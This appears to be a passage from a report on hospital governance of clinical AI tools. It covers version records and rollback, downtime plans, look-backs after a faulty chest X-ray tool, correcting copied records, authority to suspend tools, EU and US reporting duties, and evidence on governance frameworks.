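Hospitals should record the version, threshold and input file behind each output. These records show which patients a faulty version affected and let a hospital return to the previous version (rollback). Rollback is quick if the company still supports the old version and it works with the current scanners. It stops a bad update from causing new errors at every site that rolls back. It cannot help if the old version has the same fault, or if the errors come from a change in the patients rather than the software. In those cases the hospital has to restrict the tool, switch it off or wait for a repair. Retraining sometimes works. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which updating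 a model that predicts kidney injury improved its performance.

Switching a tool off can cause new errors unless staff know how to work without it. A downtime plan for the X-ray software would specify who sorts the reading queue, how the screen shows that the software is off, and what happens to films it has already moved to the back of the queue. Staff should also practise the plan. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend preparing such procedures in advance and say the field still needs studies of planned downtime.

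### Look-back and copied records

Withdrawing the software protects future patients. A look-back searches for patients the fault may already have affected, and version records determine how far back it goes. In a hypothetical case, a fault lasts six months and the software marks 5,000 films a month as clear at each of fifty hospitals. That makes 1.5 million films, far too many for people to read again. The hospitals could run them through the repaired software and re-read only those whose mark changed. If 1% changed, radiologists would have 15,000 films to check, or about 750 hours of work at three minutes each. A hospital that has deleted its films or cannot date the fault may be unable to carry out a look-back at all.

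The repaired software will still miss some tumours, so a patient whose mark did not change may have one. A look-back also produces false alarms and frightens people who turn out to be healthy. Staff can limit this by first removing from the list patients who have since had a clear CT, then contacting those who would benefit most from earlier treatment.

The hospital should then mark each incorrect entry as wrong but keep it readable, because somebody may have acted on it and a later doctor may need to know why. Staff add the correct finding, the date and the reason for the change beside it. They then use the record of sent messages to find everyone who received the original, send them the correction, and ask each to confirm that they have changed their own record and reviewed the patient's care.

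Copies that people or software have rewritten are harder to find. A GP's summary might contain the words "chest X-ray normal" without any link to the report, so correcting the report would not change the summary. If the error produced a diagnosis code, other services may have used it, as happened with the London man who was invited to diabetic eye screening. Staff would have to search for the code and for similar wording, and tell the patient, who may be the only person in contact with every clinic involved.

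These steps are based on how errors spread, but nobody seems to have measured how many copies of an error the steps reach. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

### Who can stop a tool

Clinicians need the authority to disregard a single output, which is one condition for meaningful oversight. Stopping the tool for everyone in a hospital is a larger decision, and the hospital needs a named person who can make it at any hour without waiting for a committee, with a deputy for when that person is away. Normally, only the company or a regulator can stop the tool at every site.

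The hospital should also agree in advance on what will trigger a suspension. Otherwise, the person in charge has to weigh an uncertain signal against the obvious disruption of suspending the tool, and may be tempted to wait for more data. Kopanitsa warns that tools can keep running while outcomes are pending, even though missing inputs already point to trouble. Someone also needs protected time to review the monitoring figures.

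Withdrawing a faulty AI tool is practical only if a service has enough staff to do the work without it. If a screening service cut its readers in line with the 44% reduction in reading workload in MASAI, switching off the AI would leave the remaining readers with about 79% more reading than they could handle (1 ÷ 0.56). The service would have to delay results, postpone appointments or give up double reading. In a comment quoted by AJMC, Jessie Gommers, lead author of the MASAI report, suggests that radiologists could use the saved time for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. That is a sensible use of the time, and it would keep them available if the AI had to be switched off, provided that they still read enough mammograms to stay in practice.

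### Reporting duties in the European Union and the United States

The law places most duties on manufacturers. EU medical device rules require them to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused but, unlike manufacturers, do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. The duty to report begins with an event, so a hospital that never checks its X-ray software may find nothing to report. A 2025 draft FDA guideline covers managing AI devices throughout their working life, but FDA guidance is not binding.

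The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices. Hospitals that use these systems will have to monitor them, suspend any that appear to endanger patients, and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act. They will also have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Tracey's lung cancer went undetected for longer than that, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period could lose the evidence it needed for a look-back.

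None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. *From Algorithm to Policy* points out that there is little evidence on how hospitals are putting the Act into practice.

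### Whether governance reduces harm

Hospitals can choose from many published frameworks that set out who should approve, monitor and withdraw AI tools. Wang, Freeman and Magrabi reviewed 77 of them in 2026. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, the review found that many were of limited use in practice or lacked comprehensive oversight mechanisms.

Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, reached a similar result with stricter criteria. They found 19 frameworks, only six of which came from primary research, and scored each from 1 to 7 on several aspects of quality. Seventeen scored 3 or less for implementability, which includes resources, obstacles and sustainability. A 2024 framework from the World Health Organization had the highest overall score but got 2 for implementability. The only framework that did well on implementability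 got 6, but it scored 2 for the methods used to develop it.

These scores measure what the documents contain, so a hospital could still use a vague framework well or fail with a detailed one. Direct evidence would require comparing patients' outcomes in hospitals with and without a given set of controls, and such evidence is scarce. The evidence for individual safeguards is uneven. A large randomised trial supports one form of AI-assisted double reading, and the Toronto trial shows that silent testing can catch a serious fault, but the case for look-backs and downtime plans rests mostly on reasoning.

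*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that extra governance requirements may delay useful tools, duplicate existing checks, favour large organisations and established companies, and widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals. If a tool would prevent more harm than it causes, patients are worse off for every month that review delays it. A small hospital might reasonably rely on a larger neighbour's validation and use its limited time for a short silent trial, since a fault in its own connection would not appear in anyone else's results.

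Hospitals could test their controls by having a team introduce a fault, such as a changed file format or a shifted threshold, into a copy of the system that does not affect patients. The monitoring staff would not know the date in advance. The team would time how long the staff took to notice the fault, reach the person with authority, and list the patients it would have affected.
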